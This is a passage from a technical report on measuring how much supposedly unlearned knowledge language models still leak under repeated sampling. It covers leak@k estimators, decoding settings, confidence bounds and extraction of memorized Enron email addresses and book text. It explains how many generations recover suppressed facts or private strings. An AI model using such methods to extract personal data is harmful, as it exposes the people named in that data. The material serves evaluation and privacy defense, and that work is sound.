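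Scores on the retain sets barely change across the grid, and Reisizadeh and colleagues describe the drop from the least random to the most random settings on TOFU as negligible. A developer could therefore lower top-p without losing much accuracy on these questions, although the tests do not measure the varied wording that users may want from sampling. The stable scores do not show that sampling affects removed knowledge more than retained knowledge, because they are averages over 200 answers, whereas leak@k takes the most revealing of k answers. Most averages on the forget set barely change either.

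### Whether top-p is the main driver

Reisizadeh and colleagues call top-p the "primary driver" of leakage on TOFU and say that temperature magnifies variability. Their evidence is that leakage stays flat at T = 1.0 with p = 0.2 but appears at T = 0.2 with p = 1.0. However, a value of 0.2 restricts sampling more for top-p than for temperature, and the comparison treats it as equally low for both. A top-p of 0.2 is close to greedy decoding at every temperature in the grid, while T = 0.2 without truncation still allows the model to sample tokens that are almost as probable as the top one.

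A simplified calculation shows how large the difference is. It assumes that only two tokens are possible at the step that decides the answer, that the removed token is the less likely one, and that the program applies temperature before top-p. The table gives the lowest probability the removed token can have at T = 1 and still have at least an even chance of appearing in 128 draws.

| Temperature | Top-p | Lowest probability at T = 1 |
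|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 or 1.0 | 0.2 | Never appears |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5% |

For an even chance of appearing at least once in 128 draws, the removed token needs a probability of about 0.54 percent per draw, or odds of 184 to 1 against. If the model chooses between only two tokens, those odds at T = 0.2 correspond to their fifth root at T = 1, about 2.8 to 1, or a probability of 26 percent. With top-p set to 0.8, the removed token remains available only if the leading token has less than 80 percent after temperature is applied, which means odds below 4 to 1 against the removed token. At T = 1, those odds must be below the fifth root of 4, about 1.32 to 1, so the threshold rises to 43 percent. Real models choose among many more tokens, so these numbers are only a guide.

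The thresholds fit the pattern on TOFU, where leakage was negligible at p = 0.2, appeared at T = 0.2 and p = 1.0, and was greatest when both settings were 1.0. They also fit a result in the appendix of an earlier version of the paper, where Reisizadeh and colleagues found no considerable leakage from any TOFU model at T = 0.2 and p = 0.8. Raising top-p from 0.2 to 0.8 had little effect at that temperature, which is hard to explain if top-p is the main driver regardless of temperature. The low temperature had probably made the leading token so dominant that top-p still removed nearly every alternative. In the appendix of a later version, Reisizadeh and colleagues instead cite the lack of considerable leakage at T = 0.8 and p = 0.2, and conclude that both settings are important.

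The better-supported conclusion is that a low enough value of either setting can prevent a leak, and that a strongly suppressed answer appears only when both are high. Which setting seems to matter more depends on the low values in the grid. Suppose the low values had been T = 0.05 and p = 0.8. Starting from T = 1 and p = 1, lowering only the temperature would raise the threshold from 0.5 percent to about 44 percent, while lowering only top-p would raise it to 20 percent, so temperature would seem to matter more.

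The finer grid on MUSE-News has the same imbalance, since most of its top-p values are close to greedy decoding but most of its temperatures are not. In the two-token example, p = 0.4 is also equivalent to greedy decoding, and at p = 0.6 the removed token needs a probability of more than 40 percent even at T = 1. At T = 0.4 with no truncation, it needs only 11 percent.

Neither grid includes a point in the range that developers commonly use, which *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives as about 0.7 for temperature and 0.9 to 0.95 for top-p. Both grids skip from p = 0.8 to p = 1.0. In the two-token example at T = 0.8, the threshold falls from 25 percent to 1.5 percent between those values. At T = 0.7 and p = 0.95, the threshold would be about 11 percent. The grids also stop at T = 1, although a short removed fact can become more likely at a somewhat higher temperature. An experimenter could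 compare temperature and top-p fairly by choosing pairs of values that make ordinary text equally varied and then measuring which one leaks more.

### Diffusion language models

In an experiment on diffusion language models, raising the temperature slightly reduced the recovery of memorized text. These models fill in hidden positions in a text over several steps, in a flexible order, instead of writing from left to right. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model with eight billion parameters, on 10,000 messages from the Enron email archive. They hid part of each 100-token excerpt and counted how many of the hidden email addresses the model restored. The visible text was at the beginning, middle or end of the excerpt, or split between the two ends.

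With greedy decoding, the model recovered 2.0 percent of the addresses when given the beginning of the excerpt and 6.3 percent when given both ends. Recovery was fairly stable at temperatures below 1, and greedy decoding did best in three of the four arrangements. Wang and Asokan suggest that the model already gave its top choice a very high probability at the positions that mattered, so moderate randomness could rarely change the output.

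This result does not contradict the rise in leakage on TOFU. Nobody had tried to remove the email addresses, so those the model could recover were often its most likely output, and the test did not take the best of many outputs. Under similar conditions, the original TOFU model's score also falls slightly with sampling, from 34.3 to 30.8 percent.

Sampling helped when Wang and Asokan drew several candidates. In a separate test, they showed the model all the text up to the address, drew 16 candidates at T = 1 and kept the one that best fitted the text after the address. LLaDA recovered 16.3 percent of addresses with greedy decoding, and this procedure added 7.1 percentage points. Llama 2, which writes from left to right, recovered 35.9 percent with greedy decoding, and the procedure added 14.0 points. The selection used extra information from the later text, but it could only choose from addresses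 that sampling had produced.

The sampler may also weaken the effect of temperature. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that diffusion software commonly adds random noise, scaled by temperature, to the logits and takes the token with the highest total. For a single position, this gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by the temperature before softmax. But LLaDA's low-confidence remasking then keeps the highest-confidence tokens and masks the others again for another attempt, so an unlikely token that wins the random draw may be masked again.

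*Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) examines samplers that reject unlikely draws in this way. At temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3, LLaDA's outputs favored the model's preferred choices at least about as strongly as those of a sampler without such rejection at T = 0.5. This suggests that setting the temperature to 1 in a diffusion model can produce much less randomness than one would expect from that setting, although the experiment did not concern memorized text.

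The number of steps has a larger effect than temperature. When a diffusion model fills several positions in one step, it chooses each token independently of the others, so the parts of an address may not fit together. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed filling order, filling the same positions in smaller steps cannot reduce the probability of an exact copy. The proof assumes that having more of the correct text never makes the rest harder to recover.

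They also fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on the Enron emails and tested it on 3,000 prompts that preceded an email address. When the model filled all the hidden positions in one step, 9 addresses had at least an even chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts. When it filled one token per step, 179 did. Wang and Asokan likewise found that recovery rose steadily with the number of steps, and that it was higher when the sampler kept the tokens with the highest confidence than when it kept random ones. Neither group started from an unlearned model. A test of such a model would need to vary the number of steps as well as temperature and top-p, because decoding in few steps can miss text that slower decoding recovers.

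## How leakage grows with the number of generations

A leak that occurs in one answer out of fifty will usually escape a test that reads a single answer, but a person who asks the question 300 times is almost certain to see it. Let q be the probability that one generation leaks. If every generation is a fresh draw from the same model, with the same prompt and settings, all k generations are safe with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

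$$P = 1-(1-q)^k$$

Hayes and colleagues checked this formula on 250 memorized Wikipedia passages. They used Pythia 6.9B's token probabilities to calculate how likely each passage was to appear at least once, and the results matched those from 1,000 actual generations per passage.

Solving the formula for k gives the number of generations needed for a leak with probability P:

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

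The Pythia 12B passage that greedy decoding missed had a 16.2 percent chance of appearing in each generation. At that rate, it takes 4 generations to have an even chance of producing the passage at least once, 14 for a 90 percent chance and 27 for a 99 percent chance. A passage with a 0.1 percent chance per generation takes 693 generations for an even chance and 2,302 for a 90 percent chance.

The formula assumes that earlier answers don't influence later ones. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption and notes that it excludes methods in which each attempt builds on the last, such as adapting a prompt after a refusal. An attacker who uses such methods may need fewer attempts than the formula predicts.

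### The definition of leak@k and its estimator

In the notation of Reisizadeh and colleagues, S₁ to S_k are the scores that a scoring rule gives to k independent generations for one question. The leak@k of that question is

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right]$$

and the reported figure is the average over all questions. With a yes-or-no rule such as the entailment score, the maximum is 1 if any of the k answers leaks and 0 otherwise. For one question, leak@k is then just 1 − (1 − q)^k, and its average is the expected share of questions that leak at least once.

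Tests of programming ability use the same quantity, called pass@k, but there a high value is good. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early code-writing model. Codex solved 28.8 percent of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2 percent with 100 attempts at each.

Nobody knows q, so a tester has to estimate leak@k from a finite number of generations. Suppose the tester draws n answers to a question and c of them leak. Now pick k of the n answers at random, without replacement. The chance that none of them leaks is the number of ways to choose k answers from the n − c safe ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The estimator is one minus that chance:

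$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. Any k of the n answers are k independent draws from the model, so each batch of k is entirely safe with probability (1 − q)^k. Averaging over all the batches does not change that expected value.

As an example, take 3 leaks in 200 answers and k = 64. A batch of 64 leaves out 136 answers, and it is safe only if all three leaks are among those 136. The first leak is left out with probability 136/200, the next with probability 135/199 and the last with probability 134/198, so

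$$\widehat{\text{leak@}64} = 1 - \frac{136 \cdot 135 \cdot 134}{200 \cdot 199 \cdot 198} \approx 0.69$$

A simpler method is to put the observed leak rate, 3/200 or 0.015, into the first formula, which gives 1 − 0.985^64, or 0.62. Chen and colleagues show that this method underestimates leakage on average. Because (1 − q)^k is a curved function of q, an observed rate that is too low reduces the estimate by more than a rate that is too high by the same amount raises it. If the true rate is 0.015, leak@64 is 0.62, but the simpler method applied to 200 answers gives an average of 0.56.

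Word overlap and other graded scores need a more general version. Reisizadeh and colleagues choose a threshold, count every score at or above it as a leak, apply the yes-or-no estimator, and average the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models to succeed within several attempts, reaches an equivalent formula more directly. If the n scores are in ascending order, from s₁ to s_n, then

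$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{i-1}{k-1}\, s_i$$

The score s_i is the highest in a batch when the batch contains it and the other k − 1 answers come from the i − 1 that rank below it. The number of such batches is the binomial coefficient C(i − 1, k − 1). For example, four answers that score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 form six possible pairs. The best score is 0.2 in one pair, 0.5 in two and 1 in three, so the estimate of leak@2 is 0.7, compared with an average score of 0.425.

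### Why 200 answers beat a single batch

Drawing 64 answers and recording the highest score also gives an unbiased estimate of leak@64, but a much noisier one. With a yes-or-no rule, the single batch can only give 0 or 1 for each question. At q = 0.015, its standard deviation is 0.49, compared with 0.23 for the estimator based on 200 answers.

Some of that improvement comes simply from drawing more answers. Three separate batches of 64 use 192 answers, and averaging them brings the standard deviation down to 0.28. The rest comes from using every possible batch of 64 within the 200 answers instead of only three. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that this always helps or at least does no harm. If M is the maximum of one batch chosen at random from the n answers, its variance splits into two parts:

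$$\mathrm{Var}(M) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\widehat{\text{leak@}k}\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(M \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)\right]$$

The last term is the noise from choosing one batch rather than another. The estimator averages over all batches, so this term disappears. When k equals n, only one batch exists, so averaging has no benefit. When k is greater than n, the estimator is undefined, as Kazdan and colleagues point out, and the tester has to extrapolate.

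The estimate gets less precise well before that limit. Any two batches of 128 from 200 answers share at least 56 answers, so averaging over them removes less noise than averaging over separate batches. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment 25 times, the standard deviation rose from 0.0011 at k = 1 to 0.0066 at k = 128. The value at k = 1 matches theory. Kazdan and colleagues give the variance for one question as q(1 − q)/n. The average of q(1 − q) over the questions equals leak@2 minus leak@1, which is 0.106 here. With 400 questions and 200 answers each, the predicted standard deviation is 0.00115.

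These figures include only the noise from resampling answers to the same questions. That is enough for TOFU if the aim is to describe results on the 400 forget-set questions. The 100 MUSE-News questions cover little of the articles, so a different set of questions could change the score by much more than resampling does.

### Results for existing unlearning methods

The table shows the leak@1 and leak@128 values that Reisizadeh and colleagues measured at T = 1 and p = 1. MUSE-Books, the other half of the MUSE benchmark, tests knowledge of the *Harry Potter* novels. The MUSE-Books figures come from an earlier version of the paper.

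| Benchmark | Scoring rule | Method | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Entailment | GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| TOFU | Entailment | NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| TOFU | Entailment | BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| MUSE-News | Word overlap | NPO | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| MUSE-Books | Word overlap | SimNPO | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| MUSE-Books | Word overlap | BLUR-NPO | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| MUSE-Books | Word overlap | NPO-SAM | 0.00 | 0.05 |
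| MUSE-Books | Word overlap | NPO | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| MUSE-Books | Word overlap | GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On TOFU, BLUR-NPO is the best of these three methods. It leaks in about 11 percent of generations, but over 128 generations it leaks on 55 percent of the questions. In the earlier version of the paper, the score of the original model, before unlearning, rises from 0.287 to 0.891, so GradDiff is only about 6 points below it at k = 128. Some of this leakage comes from guessing rather than surviving knowledge, since the retrained reference model also guesses some answers correctly.

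ROUGE-L recall gives partial credit, so NPO's score of 0.94 on MUSE-News does not mean that it leaked on 94 percent of the questions. If the correct answer is "The SNP's new treasurer", a rambling reply that contains "the" and later "new" earns some credit, and the best of 128 rambling replies will earn more. The score still shows that the best reply usually contained most or all of the words in the correct answer.

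A large number of generations does not always produce a large leak. On MUSE-Books, all the methods score zero with greedy decoding, and most stay near zero even at k = 128. But a working model should occasionally match a word of the answer by chance, so GradDiff's score of 0.00 over 128 tries per question more likely reflects damaged output than clean forgetting. The two are hard to tell apart without a retrained model for comparison.

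### Why the average rises more slowly than the simple formula

NPO's average leak rate on TOFU is 0.206. If every question leaked at that rate, leak@8 would be 1 − 0.794^8, or 0.84, and nearly every question would have leaked by k = 32. The measured leak@8 is only 0.476 because leak rates vary widely between questions, and the formula works for each question separately but not for the average. Some questions leak in most answers, so further attempts add little to their score, while others leak so rarely that dozens of attempts are not enough.

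A few leak@k values are enough to measure how unequal the rates are. For a yes-or-no score, 1 − leak@k is the average of (1 − q)^k over the questions. It is the expected share of questions that are still safe after k answers, or the safe share for short. The variance of the leak rates follows from the first two values:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = (1-\text{leak@}2) - (1-\text{leak@}1)^2$$

In the series of 25 repetitions, GradDiff has a leak@1 of 0.261 and a leak@2 of 0.367, which imply a standard deviation of 0.29, larger than the average rate. The paper labels this series RULE-GradDiff, the name of a remedy it proposes, but the numbers match those for plain GradDiff elsewhere in the paper, so the label is probably a mistake.

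NPO's safe share at k = 128 is 0.255. A question with a leak rate of 2 percent or more has at most a 7.5 percent chance of staying safe through 128 answers, so such questions alone cannot account for a safe share this large. At least 19 percent of the questions, or about 78 of the 400, must leak in fewer than 2 percent of answers. A test with only a few generations per question would probably find no leaks on most of them.

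*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the shape of the resulting curve. It starts from a puzzle in other kinds of repeated sampling. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) had found that the share of problems a model solves keeps growing over four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts. On a set of real software issues, one coding model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The growth often followed a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. But if each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, the chance that all k attempts fail should fall exponentially, as (1 − q)^k, which is far faster than a power law.

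Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed on 128 mathematics problems that individual problems follow the exponential formula. The power law appears only in the average, and it comes from problems with success rates near zero. As k grows, the easier problems tend to be solved first, so those still unsolved are increasingly hard. They prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b at large k when the density of success rates q near zero is proportional to q^(b−1). The converse also holds under mild conditions. When many success rates are near zero, b is small and growth is slow. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had also obtained power-law decay from a statistical model of repeated attempts.

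### Testing the fitted curve

Reisizadeh and colleagues summarize each model's growth with one number, γ, in the curve

$$L_k = 1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

where L_k stands for leak@k. Each doubling of k multiplies the safe share by 2^(−γ), so a small γ means slow growth. For NPO on TOFU, the curve predicts about 0.73 at k = 128. That implies a γ of about 0.22, or a 14 percent cut in the safe share with each doubling. The measured value is 0.745, so the curve is off by the equivalent of about 6 questions out of 400. For LoUK, the method of Cha and colleagues, it predicts 0.52 while the measured value is 0.602, an error of about 33 questions.

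In the TOFU results, every fitted curve ends below the measured value at k = 128. In GradDiff's full series, the first doubling, from one answer to two, cuts the safe share by 14 percent, and the cut grows with each doubling until it reaches 21 percent for the last, from 64 to 128. A curve with a constant γ applies the same percentage cut at every doubling, somewhere between these two, so it is too high at first and too low at the end.

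A distribution of leak rates gives a more natural model than a fixed power. The beta distribution is a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. If leak rates follow it, the safe share after k answers is

$$1-L_k = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

GradDiff's first two values fix the beta distribution's parameters at a ≈ 0.32 and b ≈ 0.90. With these, about 22 percent of questions would leak in fewer than 1 percent of answers. The table compares the measured series with three calculations. One gives every question the same leak rate, one fits the power curve to the whole series by least squares on a logarithmic scale, and one uses the beta distribution with only the first two values as input.

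| k | Measured | Same rate for all | Power curve | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.454 | 0.396 | 0.367 |
| 4 | 0.474 | 0.702 | 0.506 | 0.473 |
| 8 | 0.573 | 0.911 | 0.597 | 0.568 |
| 16 | 0.658 | 0.992 | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| 32 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.718 |
| 64 | 0.785 | 1.000 | 0.780 | 0.773 |
| 128 | 0.830 | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.818 |

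The beta distribution uses only two of the eight values but comes within about 1 percentage point of every later one. It also reproduces the acceleration, with its safe share falling by 14 percent at the first doubling and by about 20 percent at the last, close to its long-run rate. Its final leakage estimate is still slightly low, which suggests that GradDiff has somewhat fewer questions with extremely low leak rates than the beta distribution implies.

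Kazdan and colleagues give several reasons to distrust curves fitted to such values. The points are not independent, because a tester computes all of them from the same generations. For a single question with some leaks and some safe answers, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other k. The points also differ in precision, which ordinary least squares ignores. A power law may not apply to the data, or may apply only at values of k larger than those tested. In their experiments on mathematics, coding and harmful requests, straight-line fits on logarithmic scales often predicted success rates above 100 percent.

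The curve that Reisizadeh and colleagues use cannot exceed 1, so it avoids that failure. It roughly describes growth between 1 and 128 generations but would probably understate leakage beyond that, since the measured curves are already rising above it. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem, and they draw more samples for the problems with the fewest successes. Their method predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per problem more accurately than earlier methods did. A fitted beta distribution can still be wrong for a particular benchmark, however many samples the tester draws.

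### Why the average score hides the change

NPO's average leak rate on TOFU barely changes under sampling because the questions that leaked under greedy decoding leak less often (their average rate falls from 1.0 to 0.624), while the questions that were safe start to leak (at an average rate of 0.107). If a user asks each of the 400 questions once, greedy decoding leaks on 76 and sampling on about 82, but about 35 of those 82 are questions that a greedy test would have passed. If the user asks each question 128 times, greedy decoding still leaks on only the same 76, because it gives the same answer every time. Sampling leaks at least once on about 298. Even if those include all 76 greedy leaks, the other 222 or so are more than two thirds of all the questions that looked safe under greedy decoding.

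Sampling therefore does not necessarily raise average leakage. It makes the answers that greedy decoding always reveals less likely to appear, but it sometimes leaks answers to many more questions. The average is a sensible measure of how many leaked answers a service will produce when each user asks once, while the maximum is a better measure of how many separate facts one user could obtain by asking repeatedly.

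The safe questions also differ greatly in how often they leak. If all of them leaked at 0.107 and all the unsafe ones at 0.624, leak@8 would be 0.67, above the measured 0.476. Nearly every question would also have leaked by k = 128, but about a quarter have not. The average of 0.107 must come largely from a minority of the safe questions that leak often, while many others hardly leak.

The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues found that a code model with 679 million parameters solved the most problems on a single attempt at a temperature of 0.2, but the most within 100 attempts at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the model less reliable on problems it usually solves, but gives it more chances on the rest. The gain outweighs the loss with 100 attempts, but not with one. A low temperature that gives the highest leak rate on single answers may therefore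 not give the highest leak@128.

A weakness of using the maximum is that it assumes somebody can recognize the most revealing answer. The scoring rule can, because it compares each answer with the correct one. Chen and colleagues make the same point about pass@k, which in effect lets an oracle that has the tests pick the best program. Their fine-tuned model Codex-S solved 37.7 percent of problems with one attempt and 77.5 percent when the oracle chose from 100 attempts. It solved only 44.5 percent when they instead chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, so most of the benefit of repeated attempts depended on the oracle.

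Whether an attacker can check which output is correct depends on the secret. Hayes and colleagues note that people can independently check many sensitive strings, such as phone numbers and credit card numbers, so a correct one is useful even if it comes with a hundred wrong ones. Copyrighted text may cause harm just by appearing in an output. But a person who asks 128 times for an author's name, and gets the right one twice among dozens of plausible alternatives, may have no way to tell which name is right.

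## Bounding and computing leak probabilities too small to see in a few samples

A small sample without leaks does not rule out rare leaks. If a question leaks in 1 percent of answers, a tester who draws 200 answers will see no leak about 13 percent of the time. The tester can still use the sample to calculate an upper bound on the leak probability. With access to the model's token probabilities, the tester can often compute leak probabilities far too small for sampling to detect.

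### What a sample without leaks proves

If each answer leaks with probability q, all n answers are safe with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives the largest leak probability that would still produce a leak-free sample one time in twenty:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The result is a 95 percent upper confidence bound. If a tester repeated the whole procedure many times, the bound would fall below the true leak probability at most 5 percent of the time, whatever that probability is. Using 0.01 instead of 0.05 gives 99 percent confidence.

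| Answers without a leak | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 20.6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 0.45% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.046% |

One safe answer drawn at random is almost no evidence that the model won't leak. Even 200 safe answers are weak evidence, because they are consistent with a leak probability of 1.5 percent, and at that rate a user who asks the question another 128 times has about an 85 percent chance of seeing at least one leak. To bring the upper bound on the leak probability below 0.1 percent, a tester needs 2,995 answers per question without a leak, or about 1.2 million for TOFU's 400 questions.

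Each bound applies to one question, so among 400 bounds at 95 percent confidence, about 20 could be too low by chance. A tester who wants all 400 to hold at once with 95 percent confidence can divide the 5 percent by 400, which raises the bound for a question with no leak in 200 answers from 1.5 to 4.4 percent. This correction is unnecessary if none of the 400 questions leaked. Any question with a leak probability above 1.5 percent would have leaked at least once in its 200 answers more than 95 percent of the time, so the 1.5 percent bound covers even the question with the highest leak probability.

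### Bounds when some answers leak

Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934 and also works when some answers leak. If c of n answers leak, the bound is the value u at which a sample would contain c or fewer leaks with probability α:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05. When c is 0, the sum has one term, (1 − u)^n, and the equation reduces to the earlier one. Three leaks in 200 answers give an observed rate of 1.5 percent and a 95 percent bound of 3.8 percent. The method assumes only that the answers are independent draws at the same settings. It bounds the rate at which the scoring rule reports leaks, so the true leak rate may exceed the bound if the rule misses some.

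Word overlap gives graded scores, so a tester has to decide how high a score counts as a leak. One option is to fix a threshold before the test and apply Clopper–Pearson to the number of answers above it. Scholten and colleagues also offer a bound that holds for every threshold at once, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. If F_n(x) is the share of the n answers that score x or less, then with confidence 1 − α,

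$$P(\text{score} > x) \le 1 - F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

The square root is a safety margin that covers the whole distribution of scores, so a tester can look at all the results before choosing a threshold. But this makes the bound much looser for rare leaks. With 1,024 answers and 99 percent confidence, the margin is 4.7 percentage points. If no answer exceeds the threshold, the DKW upper bound on the leak probability is 4.7 percent, compared with 0.45 percent for Clopper–Pearson. Reducing the DKW margin to half a percentage point would take about 92,000 answers.

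The DKW bound is more useful for comparing whole distributions. On one TOFU question, Scholten and colleagues found pairs of unlearned models with the same ROUGE-L score under greedy decoding but clearly different spreads of scores over 1,024 sampled answers.

### An upper bound is not a leak rate

In 2024, Scholten and colleagues ran an early test of these methods on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained a keyword for the question. With greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have succeeded, but when they sampled answers, the upper bound on the leak probability exceeded 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions.

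This result means that the test could not rule out leak rates above 10 percent for those questions, though the true rates may be lower. The upper bound depends on the number of answers sampled as well as the number that leaked. After 20 answers without a leak, the 95 percent upper bound is 13.9 percent, so a test that small could give every question a bound above 10 percent without finding any leaks.

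The sample in this experiment was large enough to avoid that problem. Scholten and colleagues normally drew 1,024 answers and used 99 percent confidence. At those settings, the bound exceeds 10 percent only if about 80 or more answers leak, or roughly 8 percent of them. The finding is therefore good evidence that sampling often produced the keywords, although a keyword can also appear in a wrong answer.

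When none of the sampled answers to a question leak, the bound usually overstates the risk. If leak rates follow the beta distribution fitted earlier to GradDiff's results on TOFU, questions with no leak in 200 answers would leak at an average rate of about 0.16 percent, roughly a tenth of the 95 percent bound.

A bound also applies only to the decoding settings used to draw the samples. Scholten and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9, so their bounds do not apply to a user who sets top-p to 1.

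### Computing the probability of a known text

A tester who knows the exact text to look for can compute its probability instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample. Teacher-forced scoring runs the prompt and the text through the model to get the probabilities of possible tokens at each position, given the correct tokens before it. The tester applies the chosen temperature and truncation to the probabilities at each position, then multiplies those of the tokens in the text. The product is the probability that one generation reproduces the text exactly. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent.

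Hayes and colleagues use this probability to define (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A text meets the definition if the probability that it appears at least once in n independent generations is at least p. Here p is a chance of success and is unrelated to top-p. The earlier formula for the number of generations gives n when the text's computed probability replaces the leak rate.

Scoring a text this way takes no more compute than one greedy test. The logits for a fixed text do not depend on the sampler, and temperature and top-p only transform them, so one pass is enough for a whole grid of decoding settings. On TOFU, teacher-forced scoring could give the probability of each of the 400 benchmark answers at every setting with one pass per answer, instead of 720,000 sampled answers per model. The individual token probabilities would also show where unlearning had suppressed the answer, as they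 did for the single second-ranked token in the Pythia 12B example.

The calculation covers only one wording of a fact, so it gives only a lower bound on the probability of a leak. Even the short answer 669 could follow an opening such as "The replacement bus is route", and the score for 669 alone does not include such responses.

### Extraction rates for Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 excerpts from the Enron email archive, which was part of the models' training data. As in the Pythia 12B example, they calculated the probability of the next 50 tokens after a 50-token prompt, at T = 1 with a top-k of 40. With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3 percent of the excerpts. With sampling and enough attempts, the share reached a maximum of 9.04 percent. For Pythia 12B, the greedy rate was 3.07 percent and the maximum was 16.07 percent. The models produced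 emails that were not in their training data far less often.

The maximum seems to result mainly from truncation. About 9,000 of the 10,000 excerpts had a probability of exactly zero for Pythia 2.8B, because at least one token fell outside the top 40. Any other excerpt will eventually appear with enough attempts. Without truncation, every excerpt has a positive probability, so the maximum would be 100 percent. An extraction rate for sampling is therefore hard to interpret without a limit on the number of attempts.

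A computed probability can be so small that no realistic number of attempts would be likely to produce the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, scored overlapping 50-token passages from *The Da Vinci Code* with Llama 3.1 70B. They counted a passage as memorized if its probability was above a threshold based on a book the same author published after the model's training data ended. Passages that met this standard covered 68.5 percent of the novel, but those with a 95 percent chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3 percent.

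The threshold for this novel was a probability of 10^−21. Generating a passage at that level with 95 percent probability would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Developers can ignore such a passage if they are only worried about what users will see. But the probability is still evidence that the model learned the passage, so they can't ignore it if they have promised to remove the text from the model's weights.

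### When greedy decoding overstates the risk

Greedy decoding can reproduce a text that sampling rarely produces. Suppose each of a passage's 50 tokens is the model's first choice, with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces the passage every time, but sampling without truncation produces it with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. A user would need about 135 attempts for an even chance of seeing it.

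The Enron results show the same effect. If an excerpt counts as extracted once it has at least a 50 percent chance of appearing, sampling from Pythia 2.8B takes about 17 attempts to reach the greedy rate of 1.3 percent. It takes about 169 attempts if the required chance is 99.9 percent, and three if it is 10 percent. The 17- and 169-attempt figures both imply that about 130 of the 10,000 excerpts have at least a 4 percent chance of appearing per attempt.

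The greedy rate can therefore overstate how much a person who asks once or twice would extract. Hayes and colleagues note that a developer could keep extraction low by limiting the number of attempts. With fewer than 10 attempts, almost none of the excerpts were nearly certain to appear. Such a limit protects against one persistent user, but a thousand users who each ask once still make a thousand attempts in total.

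The best truncation setting for extraction also depends on the number of attempts. When an excerpt counted as extracted if a single attempt had at least a 10 percent chance of producing it, a top-k of 2 extracted about 1.5 percent of the excerpts, slightly more than greedy decoding and more than a top-k of 40 or 80. With more attempts, the two larger settings extracted more than a top-k of 2. A top-k of 2 concentrates probability on the two most likely tokens at each step, which helps extract texts that are already likely, but it rules out any text containing a token ranked third or lower.

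### Near-verbatim copies

Exact matching can miss an almost perfect copy. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 2 70B reproduced a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with different spacing around a dash. The exact text had a probability below 0.001, while near copies had a combined probability of 0.777.

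To calculate the chance that a model produces any near copy of a passage, a tester has to add up the probabilities of all the near copies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions with up to two substituted tokens, and insertions and deletions add more. The tester can't score them all, although nearly all have almost no probability.

Sampling avoids the list but needs many answers. If near copies have a combined probability of 1 percent, a tester needs about 300 answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. Estimating the probability takes more. For a small probability q, the typical relative error after n answers is about

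$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nq}}$$

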